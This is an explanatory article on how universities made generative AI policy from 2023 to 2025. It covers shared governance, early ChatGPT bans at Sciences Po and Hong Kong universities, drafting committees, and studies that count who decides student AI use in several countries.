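# How universities made generative AI policy, 2023 to 2025

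## How universities decide, and what generative AI asked them to decide

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or other content on request. OpenAI released the best-known example, ChatGPT, in November 2022. Universities spent the next three years working out what students and staff could do with generative AI, which products to pay for, and who had the authority to decide either question. People used "AI policy" to refer to all of these decisions, although they were the responsibility of different offices and some were not the responsibility of any particular office.

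### Who holds which powers

An American university has a governing board at the top, whose members are usually called trustees or regents. State governors appoint most public boards, and private boards generally choose their own successors, according to AGB, the association that represents them. The board holds final legal authority and hires the president, who runs the institution. Under the president, the provost oversees the deans and the academic programmes. The chief information officer (CIO) runs networks, software and data security. A teaching centre advises instructors on course design but cannot give orders.

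Faculty take part through an elected senate or assembly, which typically votes on curriculum and academic regulations and can only make recommendations on most other matters. Where faculty have a union, it bargains over pay and working conditions, and a signed contract binds the administration in a way that a senate resolution does not. Individual instructors set and grade assignments. With AI, this power grew into course-level discretion, meaning that each instructor decides what AI use a course allows.

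Under the American principle of shared governance, the board, administration and faculty each have authority over some of a university's decisions. The standard text is the 1966 *Statement on Government of Colleges and Universities*, which the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), a membership body and union for academics, drew up with national associations of colleges and of governing boards. The statement gives the board final authority, but the board entrusts administration to the president and deans, and teaching and research to the faculty. Faculty have "primary responsibility" for curriculum, methods of instruction, research and faculty appointments. A president or board should overrule them on those matters only in exceptional circumstances, and should give reasons. The board, administration and faculty should all have a voice in budgets.

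The text matters most at universities that have written its terms into a faculty handbook or a union contract. It has no legal force of its own, and its drafters did not intend it as a blueprint for any particular campus.

The 1966 *Statement on Government of Colleges and Universities* predates chatbots and does not settle whether a campus-wide AI licence is a method of instruction, where faculty come first, or infrastructure like the email system, which the administration buys and then announces. The AAUP's *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions*, a committee report from May 2025, places AI and other educational technology under the faculty's responsibility for instruction. The 1966 text supports that reading fairly well for a tool that students use in coursework, and much less well for one that drafts memos in the payroll office. A general-purpose chatbot can be used for both,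 so faculty and administrators can each cite the 1966 text to support their position.

British universities divide authority among a council, a senate or academic board that oversees academic standards, and an executive under a vice-chancellor. The Chartered Governance Institute's *Can governance reform restore confidence in UK universities* calls this the "tripartite" model. The governing body has more authority than in the AAUP's text. The Committee of University Chairs' *Code of Higher Education Governance* (2026), written for England, Wales and Northern Ireland, makes the board ultimately responsible even for ensuring that academic governance works, though the board should not manage the institution. Bogue and MacLennan (2021), in *Effective governance in English Universities*, found that academics were more involved in universities that predate 1992 than in newer ones, where lay members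 and a large executive team have more influence. Oxford is unusual in that Congregation, the assembly of its academics and senior staff, approves changes to the statutes and elects members of the council (University of Oxford, *The University's governance structure*).

Australia has a similar three-part structure. The Parliament of Australia's *University governance in Australia* describes councils of 10 to 21 members, academic boards, and management under a vice-chancellor. National standards require each university to have structures that give its council and management competent advice, rather than binding decisions, on academic matters. The national regulator, TEQSA, can attach conditions to a university's registration or cancel it. So an Australian vice-chancellor deciding how to handle AI in assessment had to satisfy the regulator as well as an academic board.

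### Six decisions under one name

*In the Room Where It Happens*, an EDUCAUSE Review article by four university staff members who had advised dozens of institutions, described campuses where several groups were discussing AI without knowing of each other. (EDUCAUSE is the American association for information technology in higher education.) The IT office, the teaching centre, the library and the accessibility office might each be writing guidance or testing tools. They were often working on different questions, which helps explain why they didn't know of each other's work.

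| Decision | A typical question | Who usually has the say |
|---|---|---|
| Student use | May a student outline an essay with ChatGPT? | The instructor, within misconduct rules that a senate or academic board approves |
| Research use | May a doctoral researcher use it to analyse interviews? | Supervisors, research and ethics offices, funders, journals |
| Data protection | May an adviser paste in a student's record? | The CIO, privacy officers, lawyers |
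| Purchasing | Should everyone get a paid account? | The president or CIO with the procurement office; the board, if the sum is large |
| Detection | Does a detector's score count as evidence of cheating? | Split between IT, the conduct office and instructors |
| Administrative use | May admissions staff summarise applications with it? | Heads of units, human resources, lawyers |

University guidance paid much more attention to student use than to research. For *Analysis of UK Guidance* (2026), Uttley searched the public web pages of 44 British universities in September 2025 and found that 27 offered only student-focused or assessment-related guidance, while only 12 had anything specific to research. The pattern was similar on the continent. Times Higher Education's *Two-thirds of universities report AI use among doctoral students* (2026) describes a survey of 217 European universities, in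 which more than two-thirds said their doctoral researchers were using AI but only a small proportion were drawing up guidelines for them.

Technology and security staff were more often involved in buying AI products than teaching and learning staff were. When EDUCAUSE polled 270 of its members about these purchases in May 2025, 94% said that technology staff took part and 85% said that security and privacy staff did. Only 58% said that teaching and learning staff took part, although 86% reported that their institution was using AI products for teaching and learning.

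AI detectors, which estimate whether AI wrote a text, are the awkward case because they involve three kinds of decision. Subscribing to one is a purchase, uploading student essays to it is a data-protection matter, and relying on its score in a misconduct hearing is a question about evidence. An office can make any one of these decisions without noticing that it has partly decided the others.

The best figures for administrative use come from EDUCAUSE's *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education*, an autumn 2025 survey with 1,960 responses. Two in five respondents had used AI to write policies or procedures. When asked who had authority over the rules for AI at work, 59% named institution-wide leadership, 53% IT and 38% an AI committee; respondents could choose several. The list of answers did not include a faculty senate. That is reasonable if "work" means office work, but a professor's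 work is teaching and research, which the 1966 Statement assigns to the faculty.

### Policy and guidance

A policy is a binding rule that a body with authority has adopted. Guidance is advice that nobody formally has to follow. Regulators tend to distinguish the two carefully. TEQSA's *Guidance note* on academic governance, for example, includes a reminder that the definitive instruments are the Act and the national standards. Universities were less careful, and the same text could be both. For example, a provost's web page might offer three model syllabus statements on AI. Instructors can ignore all three, but if an instructor puts one in a syllabus, it binds the students in that course.

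The distinction between guidance and formal policy also changes the figures considerably. EdCentral's *UNESCO survey* reports that nearly two-thirds of the universities in a UNESCO survey either had guidance on AI or were developing it, but all of them hosted a UNESCO chair or network, so they were not a random sample. Media & Learning's *OECD urges systematic policies as GenAI use in universities becomes near-universal* reports that 19% of universities in UNESCO's 2025 survey had a formal AI policy.

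### From November 2022 to the end of 2025

- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- April 2023: Nearly a third of American college students were regular users of generative AI, while 71% of instructors and administrators had never tried it. The figures come from a survey by the consulting firm Tyton Partners, in Campus Technology's *More than Half of Students Will Use AI Writing Tools* (2023). About half the students said they would carry on even if their institution forbade it.
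- May 2023: Fewer than 10% of more than 450 schools and universities in another UNESCO survey had a policy or formal guidance, according to DJS Research's *Less than 10% of educational institutions have formal guidance*. Two of them had something close to a ban.
- 2024: In EDUCAUSE's first AI Landscape Study, 23% of respondents said their institution had an AI-related acceptable-use policy.
- November 2024: EDUCAUSE asked again, and 39% said yes. EDUCAUSE (2025) published the result the following February.
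- February 2025: California State University announced a system-wide contract with OpenAI.
- Spring 2025: Many institutions had still not begun formal discussions, by the account of the four writers in EDUCAUSE Review.
- September and October 2025: 94% of respondents to EDUCAUSE's survey on AI at work had used AI tools for their jobs in the past six months. Only 54% knew of any policy or guideline covering that use.

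The 23% and 39% are shares of respondents, though people often repeat them as shares of institutions. EdTech Magazine (2026), for instance, wrote that the number of institutions with such policies rose from 23% in 2024 to 39% in 2025. According to slides by Jenay Robert, a senior researcher at EDUCAUSE, 830 people answered in the first study and 783 in the second, which ran from 4 to 19 November 2024. The "2025" figure therefore describes the position two years after ChatGPT's release. In that second study, 19% of respondents did not know whether their institution had such a policy, and 42% said it had none. Among those who answered yes or no, 52% at the largest institutions said yes, compared with 40% at the smallest.

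An acceptable-use policy covers what people may do with an institution's computers, accounts and data, so a university with careful classroom guidance but no such policy would correctly count as a "no".

In the newest survey, Tyton Partners' *Time for Class 2026* (2026), conducted in April and May 2026, 32% of administrators reported an institution-wide AI policy, compared with 39% in EDUCAUSE's survey. The gap alone is weak evidence that universities had begun repealing their policies, because Tyton asked a different and narrower question of a different sample. Tyton's own figure was up from 3% in 2023, according to D2L's *AI Is Here. The Question Now Is What You Do With It*. Another 55% of institutions were working on a policy in 2026, and 9% expected never to have one. In Every Learner Everywhere's *Time for Class 2026 Highlights the Intersection of AI-Integrated Assessment and Student*,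 Hadley Dorn, who co-wrote the Tyton study, said one reason for the delay was that institutions did not want to publish something that would be out of date within a year.

### Documents, surveys and purchasing records

Published documents give the exact wording of a rule and sometimes its date and the body that approved it, but they can be hard to find. Illingworth (2026), in *What UK university AI policies actually do*, looked for the AI policies of 163 British institutions on one day in February 2026, without logging in, and found 96. Searches found nothing for 28 of the others, and the addresses for the remaining 39 no longer led to an AI policy. Some of the missing policies are probably behind a university login, which is why Uttley did not treat the absence of a public document as evidence that no policy existed.

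Wording can also mislead. Illingworth used a keyword count to classify 83 of the 96 policies as focused on "education" rather than detection and punishment. After reading 19 of them closely, Illingworth judged that the count had misclassified 12, most of which used the vocabulary of learning to set out compliance procedures. This is one reader's judgement on a sample chosen for variety, but it is a good reason not to trust word counts alone.

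A bigger gap is that a finished policy rarely records the options its drafters rejected. The published page looks the same whether or not the committee discussed a ban, a one-year wait or a smaller licence. Minutes, drafts and emails can show whether it did, and journalists and faculty can sometimes get them from public universities through open-records laws. Private universities seldom have to release them.

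Surveys cover what policy documents leave out, such as whether anyone knows a rule exists or thinks it works. In Tyton's 2026 data, where an institution-wide policy existed, 44% of administrators and 22% of faculty believed it was effective. But the results depend heavily on who responds. In an AAUP survey, 71% of respondents said that administrators overwhelmingly led AI decisions, but only about 500 of the 5,000 members invited chose to respond. Question wording also limits what the results can show. The questionnaire for EDUCAUSE's autumn 2025 study, *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education Survey*, grouped "policies or guidelines" together, so its 54% figure doesn't show how many institutions had binding rules.

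Purchasing records (contracts, invoices, board approvals) are the most concrete of the three kinds of evidence. They record the price, date, number of accounts and signatory, and can show whether the university invited competing offers. They provide little evidence of whether anyone used the product. They also miss AI that vendors add to software the university already licenses. In EDUCAUSE's May 2025 poll, only 36% of institutions with AI-related purchasing procedures reviewed products again after first buying them. Small purchases on a university card can also escape formal review.

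Much AI use also fell outside university contracts. In autumn 2025, 56% of EDUCAUSE's respondents had done work with AI tools that their institution did not provide. D2L reports that by spring 2026, 24% of faculty and 39% of students were paying for AI, and personal subscriptions do not appear in university accounts.

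## The first responses in 2023 and the committees that drafted them

Universities began issuing rules on ChatGPT within weeks of its release. Aarhus University in Denmark was the first of the world's 500 top-ranked universities to do so, on 3 January 2023. The early rules mostly addressed the worry that students would hand in work they had not written. WCET, an American association for digital learning, surveyed institutions and found the same emphasis in campus discussions. Of the institutions surveyed, 65% intended to have a policy but had not yet produced one.

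### Early bans and their exceptions

Sciences Po, a Paris university that specialises in the social sciences, announced a ban on ChatGPT on 27 January 2023. Its provost, Sergei Guriev, emailed all students and faculty. The ban was meant to prevent fraud and plagiarism, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronews (2023).

Sciences Po forbade students to use ChatGPT for written work or presentations "without transparent referencing", with exceptions for specific course purposes under a course leader's supervision. A student who openly cited ChatGPT was arguably not breaking the rule. Penalties went as far as exclusion from French higher education. Université Paris 1's *University Codes of Conduct in the Use of ChatGPT* (2023) reproduces the press release as a true-or-false reading exercise, in which "false" is the correct answer to whether Sciences Po barred students from ChatGPT under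 all circumstances.

Sciences Po later moved towards letting instructors decide on AI use. Its *Frequently Asked Questions*, an undated list for teaching staff, includes questions about whether they can authorise AI for written assignments and whether they can prohibit it in a particular one. The second question suggests that there was no blanket ban when the list was written.

The University of Hong Kong (HKU) issued its ban on Friday 17 February, the first in the city according to CGTN's *University of Hong Kong issues interim ban on ChatGPT, AI-based tools* (2023). Ian Holliday, the vice-president for teaching and learning, prohibited ChatGPT and all other AI-based tools in classes, coursework and assessment unless the course instructor gave written permission. HKU defined plagiarism as the unacknowledged use of "another person's work", so Holliday specified in *About ChatGPT*, the message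 announcing the ban, that an AI tool would count as "another person" under this definition.

Holliday called the ban an interim measure. It was the middle of a semester, students had assessments every week, and a long-term policy would take a while. On 3 August HKU announced that it was ending the ban, as RTHK's *HKU drops ban on students using AI tools* (2023) reported.

Hong Kong Baptist University banned ChatGPT for class work within a week of HKU's ban. The Star's *Hong Kong's Baptist University bans students from using ChatGPT for class work* (2023) quoted a final-year student, Daria Ting Lok-yee, who thought a quick way of writing papers would be unfair to people who worked hard on theirs.

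According to the South China Morning Post's *2 universities in Hong Kong embrace use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*, the University of Science and Technology let staff write their own guidelines, and the Chinese University of Hong Kong told students that they needed a tutor's permission to use ChatGPT for an assignment. The newspaper described both universities as embracing the tool, although the Chinese University's rule is very close to HKU's, which newspapers reported as a ban.

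OpenAI had not officially opened ChatGPT to registration in Hong Kong when all of this happened. *Examining the use of ChatGPT in public universities in Hong Kong*, a review of local newspapers from December 2022 to July 2023, sorts the responses of the city's eight public universities into three phases: procrastination, remediation and adaptation. It recommends that universities make timely but temporary announcements, which is roughly what HKU did.

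The international figures have the same problem with labels. Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Waiting, Banning, and Embracing*, looked for ChatGPT policies at the top 500 universities in the QS World University Rankings, up to 2 May 2023, and found them at 132 (26%). Of those, 89 (67%) "embraced" ChatGPT and 43 banned it. The "embrace" category includes universities that set no limits at university level, and most of the bans let individual instructors make exceptions. So the two groups differed mainly in what a student could do if the instructor had said nothing.

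The researchers found no ChatGPT policy at 368 of the 500 universities, so the 67% is a share of the remaining 132. Only 18% of all 500 had a policy that embraced ChatGPT. Students at the 368 were still subject to whatever plagiarism rules their university already had.

Policies spread quickly during the rest of the year, at least near the top of the rankings. Moorhouse, Yeo and Wan, cited in Wu, Zhang and Carroll's *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2024), found public guidelines at 23 of the 50 top-ranked universities by June 2023. By early November, 19 of the top 20 had some form of guidance. These figures don't show a single trend, because the later sample is more prestigious. *A Framework for Developing University Policies on Generative AI Governance* (2025) lists academic reputation, English-speaking status and public attitudes toward AI among the influences that Xiao and colleagues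 identified. Researchers also haven't agreed on what counts as a "policy document", as *Navigating the Ethical and Societal Impacts of Generative AI* (2025) points out.

### What problem the policies addressed

*A critical review of GenAI policies in higher education assessment* (Luo, 2024) examined the policies of the top 20 universities in the QS rankings to see what problem each university thought it was solving. The figure of 19 comes from a search of the universities' websites by two research assistants in early November 2023.

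Luo uses a method from the political theorist Carol Bacchi to infer what people think needs to change from what they propose to do. For example, a school that punishes "at-risk" teenagers has a different problem in mind from one that gives them more support, even if both use the same phrase.

Luo found that the policies addressed several problems, including data safety, unequal access to AI tools and the need to redesign assessment. The main one was that students might submit work that was not their own, which most of the universities treated as a serious breach of academic integrity. One university, much as HKU did, told students that using generative AI was like getting help from another person unless an instructor had clearly said otherwise. Another told its departments to call in randomly selected students for "authenticity interviews" about how they had done their assignments. Some universities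 that advised instructors to design better assignments argued that this would reduce cheating, and said little about whether students would learn more.

In Luo's view, the universities gave no real account of what "original" means. They generally assumed that original work was work done without AI. But people often rework what a chatbot gives them, which makes it hard to separate their contribution from the chatbot's. Microsoft and Google have also built AI into their office software, so students may not know that they are using it. Luo suggests that the definition should depend on the discipline and on what the student is meant to learn. Creative writing usually calls for something new, for example, while lawyers routinely use templates and standard language.

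Only one of the universities discussed the question at length. It observed that people, much like AI, write by association with what they have heard and read, but still concluded that submitting AI text was similar to ghostwriting.

Luo's argument is more useful to someone designing a course than it would have been to Holliday or Guriev in early 2023. They needed a rule they could enforce in the middle of the academic year, and plagiarism regulations already had definitions and penalties. They would have had to write rules on how lecturers should use AI almost from scratch. This is probably a large part of why universities first treated the question as one about cheating, even if they thought other things mattered too.

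Luo collected only policies on assessment, so their focus on student work is unsurprising. Luo suggests that the policies may lead students to avoid AI even for legitimate learning, or to feel distrusted, but acknowledges that these are potential effects, since the study examined the texts and not the people who read them.

In *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied 104 leading American universities and found that 35 addressed plagiarism in their policies, 38 attribution and citation, and 31 the limitations of the tools. These were among the more common concerns, but about two-thirds of the universities did not address plagiarism specifically.

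Rules about student work do not cover incidents like one at Vanderbilt University in February 2023, the month of HKU's ban. An equity and diversity office there used AI to write an email to the community about a mass shooting at Michigan State University, and Vanderbilt apologised. EDUCAUSE Review's *Cross-Campus Approaches to Building a Generative AI Policy* (2023) mentions the case and says that fear of plagiarism had captured the attention of faculty and administrators. It lists many other matters a policy might have to address, such as lecturers using AI to give feedback, marketing offices generating pictures of students, and the environmental impact of running the models. WCET's list of neglected areas included data security and the rules for promotion and tenure.

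### How HKU replaced its ban

HKU has published more than most universities about how it moved from a ban to a policy, although nearly all the information comes from HKU itself. When Holliday announced the ban, he promised a broad campus debate involving teachers and students. He then led a task force to write the permanent policy.

According to its annual report (2023), HKU held two workshops on AI in education in early March, each with more than 1,000 staff and students. It then held five policy-making sessions on specific issues such as plagiarism and security. The Senate approved the policy in June, about four months after the ban.

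It is harder to find out who did the drafting. When HKU (2023) announced the policy on 3 August, it named Holliday as the leader of the task force but did not name the other members or the person who had appointed them. The best clue is the list of people who presented the policy to the press. The invitation from HKU (2023) gives four names:

- Ian Holliday, the vice-president for teaching and learning
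- Pauline Chiu, the associate vice-president for teaching and learning
- Cecilia Chan, the founding director of the teaching centre
- Flora Ng, the chief information officer and university librarian

Three of the four presenters came from the teaching side and one from IT and the library. They may not have written the policy themselves, and the task force may well have included others.

While HKU prohibited students from using AI without permission, it gave teaching staff free access to ChatGPT and similar tools. Holliday told reporters in August that this trial had shown that people could use AI tools fairly. It is hard to see how it could have shown this for assessment, since it mostly excluded students, the people whose fairness was in doubt. Holliday also said that the university had known in February that AI was "the future", which suggests that the spring's debate was more about how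 to adopt it than whether to.

HKU's IT department took the risk of funding the tools without following the university's usual procedure. New IT funding normally required tender documents with detailed requirements and the support of several departments, which could take months. Ng said in *At The University of Hong Kong, a full embrace of generative AI*, a promotional article by the supplier, Microsoft, that nobody knew what the full requirements should be.

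HKU's policy encouraged the use of generative AI in all programmes and made AI literacy a "fifth literacy", alongside oral, written, visual and digital communication. Instructors had to tell students clearly what they expected, and students had to declare and cite the tools they used. The university also encouraged other forms of assessment, including oral examinations and examinations without devices.

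HKU promised the tools free to all teachers and students from September, but The Standard's *HKU makes U turn to allow ChatGPT use* reported a limit of 20 questions a month for students. A year later Holliday (2024), in *Message from Professor Ian Holliday, Vice-President (Teaching & Learning)*, offered teachers unlimited access and students tokens worth one US dollar a month. HKU had cited fair access as one of its reasons for caution. Giving every student the same allowance partly met that concern, but students who could afford a private subscription could still do far more.

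Holliday was in charge at almost every stage. He imposed the ban, led the task force that replaced it, and then chaired a new committee that would decide which AI tools the university should adopt. Responsibility stayed with his post afterwards, since a working group under the pro-vice-chancellor for teaching and learning develops the material in HKU's *Guidance for Ethical Use of AI*.

The Senate's approval gave academics a formal say at the end of the process. Before that, staff and students could speak at large meetings. The annual report gives the attendance at these meetings but no example of a change that resulted from them.

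### Who took part in drafting

The writers of EDUCAUSE Review's 2023 article worked in instructional design, writing support and libraries. Their advice grew out of a half-day workshop on AI policy that they had run for a regional association of college technology staff. They described five ways to produce a policy, which a university could combine:

- **Task force.** A group represents the whole institution, or a smaller team writes a template and adapts it with each department.
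- **Existing governance committees.** Faculty and staff already have a role in these, and committee notes leave a record of how they decided. The disadvantage is speed, because the technology may have changed by the time they finish.
- **Design sprint.** The committee gathers views, each member sketches a draft, and the group picks one and takes it back to the people it consulted.
- **Consultant.** An outsider brings experience from elsewhere, but people may resent the cost or doubt that the outsider understands the place.
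- **Exemplar.** The university starts from another institution's policy. The writers added that a committee reluctant to borrow could ask a generative AI tool for a first draft.

HKU combined a task force with its existing governance, since the Senate had to approve what Holliday's group wrote. *Getting Started*, a guide from the State University of New York (SUNY), recommends finding out how a campus handles shared governance before choosing a process, and mentions a town hall as one place to begin.

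By May 2025 the same four writers were disappointed, writing in EDUCAUSE Review that universities had generally not involved a wide range of people in these decisions. They described the parallel groups that did not know of each other, and also IT staff who often determined institutional policy or were deeply involved in it. IT staff tend to concentrate on security, privacy, deployment and vendor contracts, so a policy that starts with them is likely to address those subjects first.

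Committees often left out accessibility offices or consulted them far too late, even though a ban can take away a tool that a disabled student relies on. Some writers had already warned in 2023 that universities often ban technologies without considering that effect.

They also warned against judging representation by counting names on a membership list. Committees often treat one person as enough to represent a whole group. If a committee meets when front-desk staff can't leave their desks, or in months when faculty don't have to be on campus, those people are members in name only.

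The writers based these observations on the institutions they had advised, not on a sample, and universities that invite an outside speaker on AI policy may be the ones having trouble with it. The writers also do the kinds of work that they think committees overlook. Still, their account of IT fits the prominence of technology staff in EDUCAUSE's purchasing poll. They also pointed out that surveys of how many universities had policies did not show who had been allowed to help write them.

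Wu and colleagues come closest to measuring who drafted the first responses. In March 2024 they recorded which units had published university-wide AI guidance at the 14 large research universities then in the Big Ten, an American athletic conference.

| Unit that published guidance | Universities (of 14) | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching centre | 12 | Course and assignment design, syllabus wording |
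| IT office | 7 | Data security, safer tools |
| Library | 5 | Research, citation, publishing |
| President or provost | 4 | Summaries, pointers to other units |
| AI centre | 3 | Mostly teaching; sometimes data and research too |
| Other units | 4 | Research, communications, student conduct, student learning |

(The figure for IT is from their table. In their text they give it as six.)

At ten of the 14 universities, more than one kind of unit had published guidance, and at the University of Minnesota five kinds had. Wu and colleagues thought the role of the president's or provost's office was ambiguous because its guidance overlapped with other units' guidance. They also noted that so many sources could make it hard for people to find everything that applied to them.

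No faculty senate is among the publishers, but this doesn't show that faculty were excluded. A teaching centre may have posted text that a committee with faculty members drafted, and most of the material was guidance, which a university can usually issue without a senate's approval.

Students seem to have played an even smaller part. Seki, Vijay and Kotturi (2026) write in *Participatory, not Punitive* that universities draft most AI policies without students and focus on penalising misuse. *A Framework for Developing University Policies on Generative AI Governance* cites a study of 60 top-ranked Asian universities that also found limited engagement with the people affected.

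Seki and colleagues tried having students draft policy recommendations without faculty. Ten graduate design students at an American university wrote ten recommendations in workshops led by two students, with no faculty present. One complaint was that students had to disclose their use of AI or not use it, while faculty faced no such expectation. A committee of faculty and administrators has some incentive not to raise this issue.

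Some institutions did involve students in making policy. Lance Eaton, one of the EDUCAUSE Review writers, had worked with students to draft policies for College Unbound, an American college. Wildman and Crovella (2023), in *Navigating the Generative AI Education Policy Landscape*, described forming policy at Boston University in dialogue with students, administrators and other faculty. In Ithaka S+R's *Taking a Student-Centered Approach*, a student who had worked on AI guidelines said that taking part made students feel more invested in their own learning.

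Sciences Po Aix, which is separate from Sciences Po in Paris, deliberately took its time. It brought students, teachers and administrative staff together in a "citizens' convention" on generative AI, outside the usual hierarchy. The resulting advisory opinion, *Convention citoyenne universitaire sur l'IA générative* (2025), appeared that June, nearly two and a half years after the Paris ban.

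## What the published policies settled, and why they came out alike

Universities drafted their AI policies in very different ways, but by 2025 most of the published policies gave the same people the same decisions. Instructors decided what AI use to allow in their courses, while central offices decided which AI products people could use for university work and what data they could enter.

*Governing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (LaFrance, 2026) documented this arrangement at America's 50 flagship universities, the leading public universities of their states. Most are large and do a lot of research, and other public universities in the state often follow their lead.

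### Fifty flagship universities

LaFrance searched the universities' websites in January 2025 and updated the collection in August, gathering about 400 items, or roughly eight per campus. Around half were rules or formal expectations, such as integrity codes, data rules and approved-tool lists. The rest, such as teaching-centre pages and answers to common questions, helped people apply them.

| What the university did | Universities (of 50) |
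|---|---|
| Left AI use in coursework to the instructor | 50 |
| Issued guidance on data or approved tools | 46 |
| Offered sample syllabus statements on AI | 44 |
| Published separate AI guidance from the IT office or a similar unit | 42 |
| Addressed AI in research | 33 |
| Mentioned equity or access | 19 |
| Named AI in its academic integrity code | 17 |
| Required students to disclose AI use | 15 |

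Another 34 universities recommended disclosure without requiring it.

LaFrance also classified the overall tone of each university's texts. Thirty-two were balanced, ten emphasised innovation and eight were restrictive, so the universities differed much more in tone than in who made the decisions.

LaFrance did all the coding alone, using ChatGPT to suggest alternative interpretations and possible blind spots. Having a single coder is a small problem for items anyone can check, such as sample syllabus wording, but a bigger one for tone, which a second reader might well have classified differently. The study also covers only what universities published, not how instructors used their discretion.

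### How the division works

A university can punish students for misusing AI even if its integrity code never mentions AI. Two-thirds of the flagships relied on general wording about unauthorised assistance. Suppose a syllabus says students may outline an essay with ChatGPT but must write it themselves. A student who has ChatGPT write a paragraph has used unauthorised assistance, and the conduct office can treat this as misconduct under the existing rule. The university's senate does not have to vote on a definition of acceptable AI use.

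The sample syllabus statements typically gave lecturers options ranging from a ban to conditional use to open use. Universities told students to check each course's rules and ask if they were unsure. LaFrance points out that this "ask first" norm suits students who already know how universities work and feel comfortable approaching a lecturer.

Central offices sorted university data by sensitivity and told people which AI products were safe for each category. Of the 46 flagship universities with data or tool guidance, 39 recommended approved tools and seven required them in some contexts.

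These rules limit instructors too. The University of Miami, for example, warned that submitting student information to an AI system could break federal privacy law unless the university had approved the system. McDonald, Johri and colleagues (2024) quote this warning among many similar ones in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education*. So a lecturer who let students use AI in an essay might still not be allowed to paste their essays into a chatbot for grading.

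Some decisions fit neither side of this division. The University of Georgia's Graduate School restricted AI in theses and dissertations unless the student had explicit approval. Berkeley asked for additional consultation before anyone automated "highly consequential" decisions. Ohio State committed to making every student in the class of 2029 fluent in AI, though a lecturer there can presumably still ban it from an essay.

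### Earlier American counts

McDonald and colleagues collected documents from 116 research universities in October and November 2023, and counted 73 of them (63%) as encouraging generative AI. That figure overstates the universities' enthusiasm. A university generally counted as encouraging AI if it supplied classroom activities that used it, and 63 of the 116 advised instructors on designing assignments that would discourage students from using it. Many universities did both, and 65 supplied sample syllabus statements so that instructors could choose.

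Wang and colleagues, whose *Generative AI in Higher Education* covers 104 leading American universities up to April 2024, found none with a complete ban. They sorted the universities into three groups:

- 57 (54.8%) left the decision to instructors
- 37 (35.6%) were undecided or unclear
- 10 (9.6%) allowed AI under conditions such as citation

Delegation probably rose less than the figures suggest (about 55% of universities in early 2024 and 100% in 2025), because the samples and categories differ. Wang and colleagues mention the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign when they describe universities without a clear policy, because it set out the benefits and challenges of AI in a neutral way. LaFrance counted Illinois among the 50 that left coursework to instructors. Illinois may have changed its guidance in between, but the same web page could also fit both descriptions, since instructors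 still have to decide when their university takes no position.

LaFrance thinks the pattern reflects conditions that public flagships share, such as state oversight and public accountability. The study has no private universities for comparison, and other evidence suggests the pattern extends beyond public flagships. *A Framework for Developing University Policies on Generative AI Governance* examined 31 top-ranked American universities, including Harvard and Yale, and found that about 70% let faculty determine AI use in their courses.

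According to a summary by Poudyal (2026) in *Mapping the Authorized Boundary*, Parker and colleagues (2025) also found widespread instructor discretion in a larger international sample of 343 universities in five countries, with regional differences in the reasons and the level of detail.

*Beyond Detection* (2026) examined 91 policies, 75 of them American, and found "total prohibition" in 14. This looks like an exception, but the coders tagged every theme that appeared in a text, so the 14 may include policies that offered a ban as one of several syllabus options.

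### Britain: principles, wording and function

The Russell Group, an association of 24 British research universities that includes Oxford and Cambridge, published five shared principles fairly early, in July 2023. Gnomon Wise lists the first three as spreading AI literacy, equipping staff to help students use the tools, and adapting teaching and assessment.

Illingworth, whose study of 96 British policies was published by the Higher Education Policy Institute, considers these principles too general to settle practical questions. Britain has several bodies meant to coordinate universities, but no model AI policy, no agreed minimum standard and no shared terms for levels of AI use. The policies ranged from long discussions of ethics to a single paragraph added to a misconduct procedure.

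Illingworth's keyword count used 34 terms associated with detection, such as "misconduct" and "penalty", and 43 associated with education, such as "literacy" and "critical thinking". Each policy's score was the share of its matches that came from the detection list, so zero meant only education terms and one meant only detection terms. The average score was 0.215, but the count misclassified most of the policies in the close reading.

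The University of Southampton's policy opens with the hope of producing "critically digitally literate" graduates. Illingworth found that the rest was mostly a list of acceptable and unacceptable uses, with an early warning that disciplinary action could affect students' marks. The policy's score of 0.081 nevertheless made it look like one of the more educational ones.

Loughborough University scored 0.364, which is still on the educational side. Its policy has students save the AI's output, write an acknowledgement, describe how they used the tool and reference it. Illingworth reads this as a system for keeping evidence in case of a misconduct investigation. The same steps could also serve as ordinary scholarly record-keeping, depending on who later asks to see the records.

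Illingworth learned more from where a policy was placed than from its vocabulary. Of the 19 policies in the close reading, seven sat mainly within rules on academic misconduct. Illingworth judged six of these to be oriented towards detection, compared with only two of the other 12. Knowing where each text came from may have influenced these judgements. Still, in all seven cases the misconduct rules were older than the AI text, so these universities had added AI to an existing procedure.

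A Durham University policy for courses it validates with theological colleges was the exception among the seven. Durham declined to use the misconduct process against AI use that was merely unwise or unethical. It also told students that their teachers should not require them to use AI. Most universities that limited instructors' discretion did so to protect data, but Durham did it to protect students who object to AI.

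### Australia, Canada and East Asia

In 2023 TEQSA, the Australian regulator, published advice on reforming assessment for AI, and in 2025 it published advice on carrying out those reforms. TEQSA emphasised evidence that students had learned, and assessments designed to allow particular uses of AI.

Poudyal applied the public rules of 20 Australian universities, as they stood in July 2026, to 15 invented cases of student AI use. Educators had discretion in at least 12 of the cases at 15 of the universities, but in only one case at Adelaide and none at Deakin, Macquarie and Sydney. These four universities come closest to an alternative to the American pattern. But at all 20, an explicit ban in an assignment's instructions decided the case, so whoever wrote the instructions kept some control.

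The universities agreed much less about what a student could do when the instructions did not mention AI. In one case, a student has AI rewrite the language of an assignment and discloses it. Poudyal classified this as clearly prohibited at five universities, permitted with conditions at five and a potential breach at eight. At the remaining two, the documents did not support any answer.

An independent coder checked a quarter of Poudyal's classifications and agreed with only 57% of them, so the exact numbers are unreliable. But if two careful readers with a codebook disagreed this often, students are unlikely to find the rules clear.

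Canada has no national regulator like TEQSA. Miron and Facciolo, in *Policy analysis of higher education institutes in Ontario, Canada*, analysed 19 integrity policies and described a regulatory gap at both provincial and federal level, which they thought had contributed to varied responses. The variation did not extend much to who decides. Ho, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Silent on Code?*, studied guidance from 14 research universities and 13 polytechnics, which are applied institutions with close links to industry. Instructors made the course-level decision at 13 of the universities and 12 of the polytechnics. Only eight of the 27 institutions had a formal policy that named AI. (An AI system did the coding, under the researchers' direction.)

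Policies differed most between the United States and East Asia. *A Framework for Developing University Policies on Generative AI Governance* counted university-level guidance issued by November 2024:

| Country | Universities studied | With guidance | Instructors decide |
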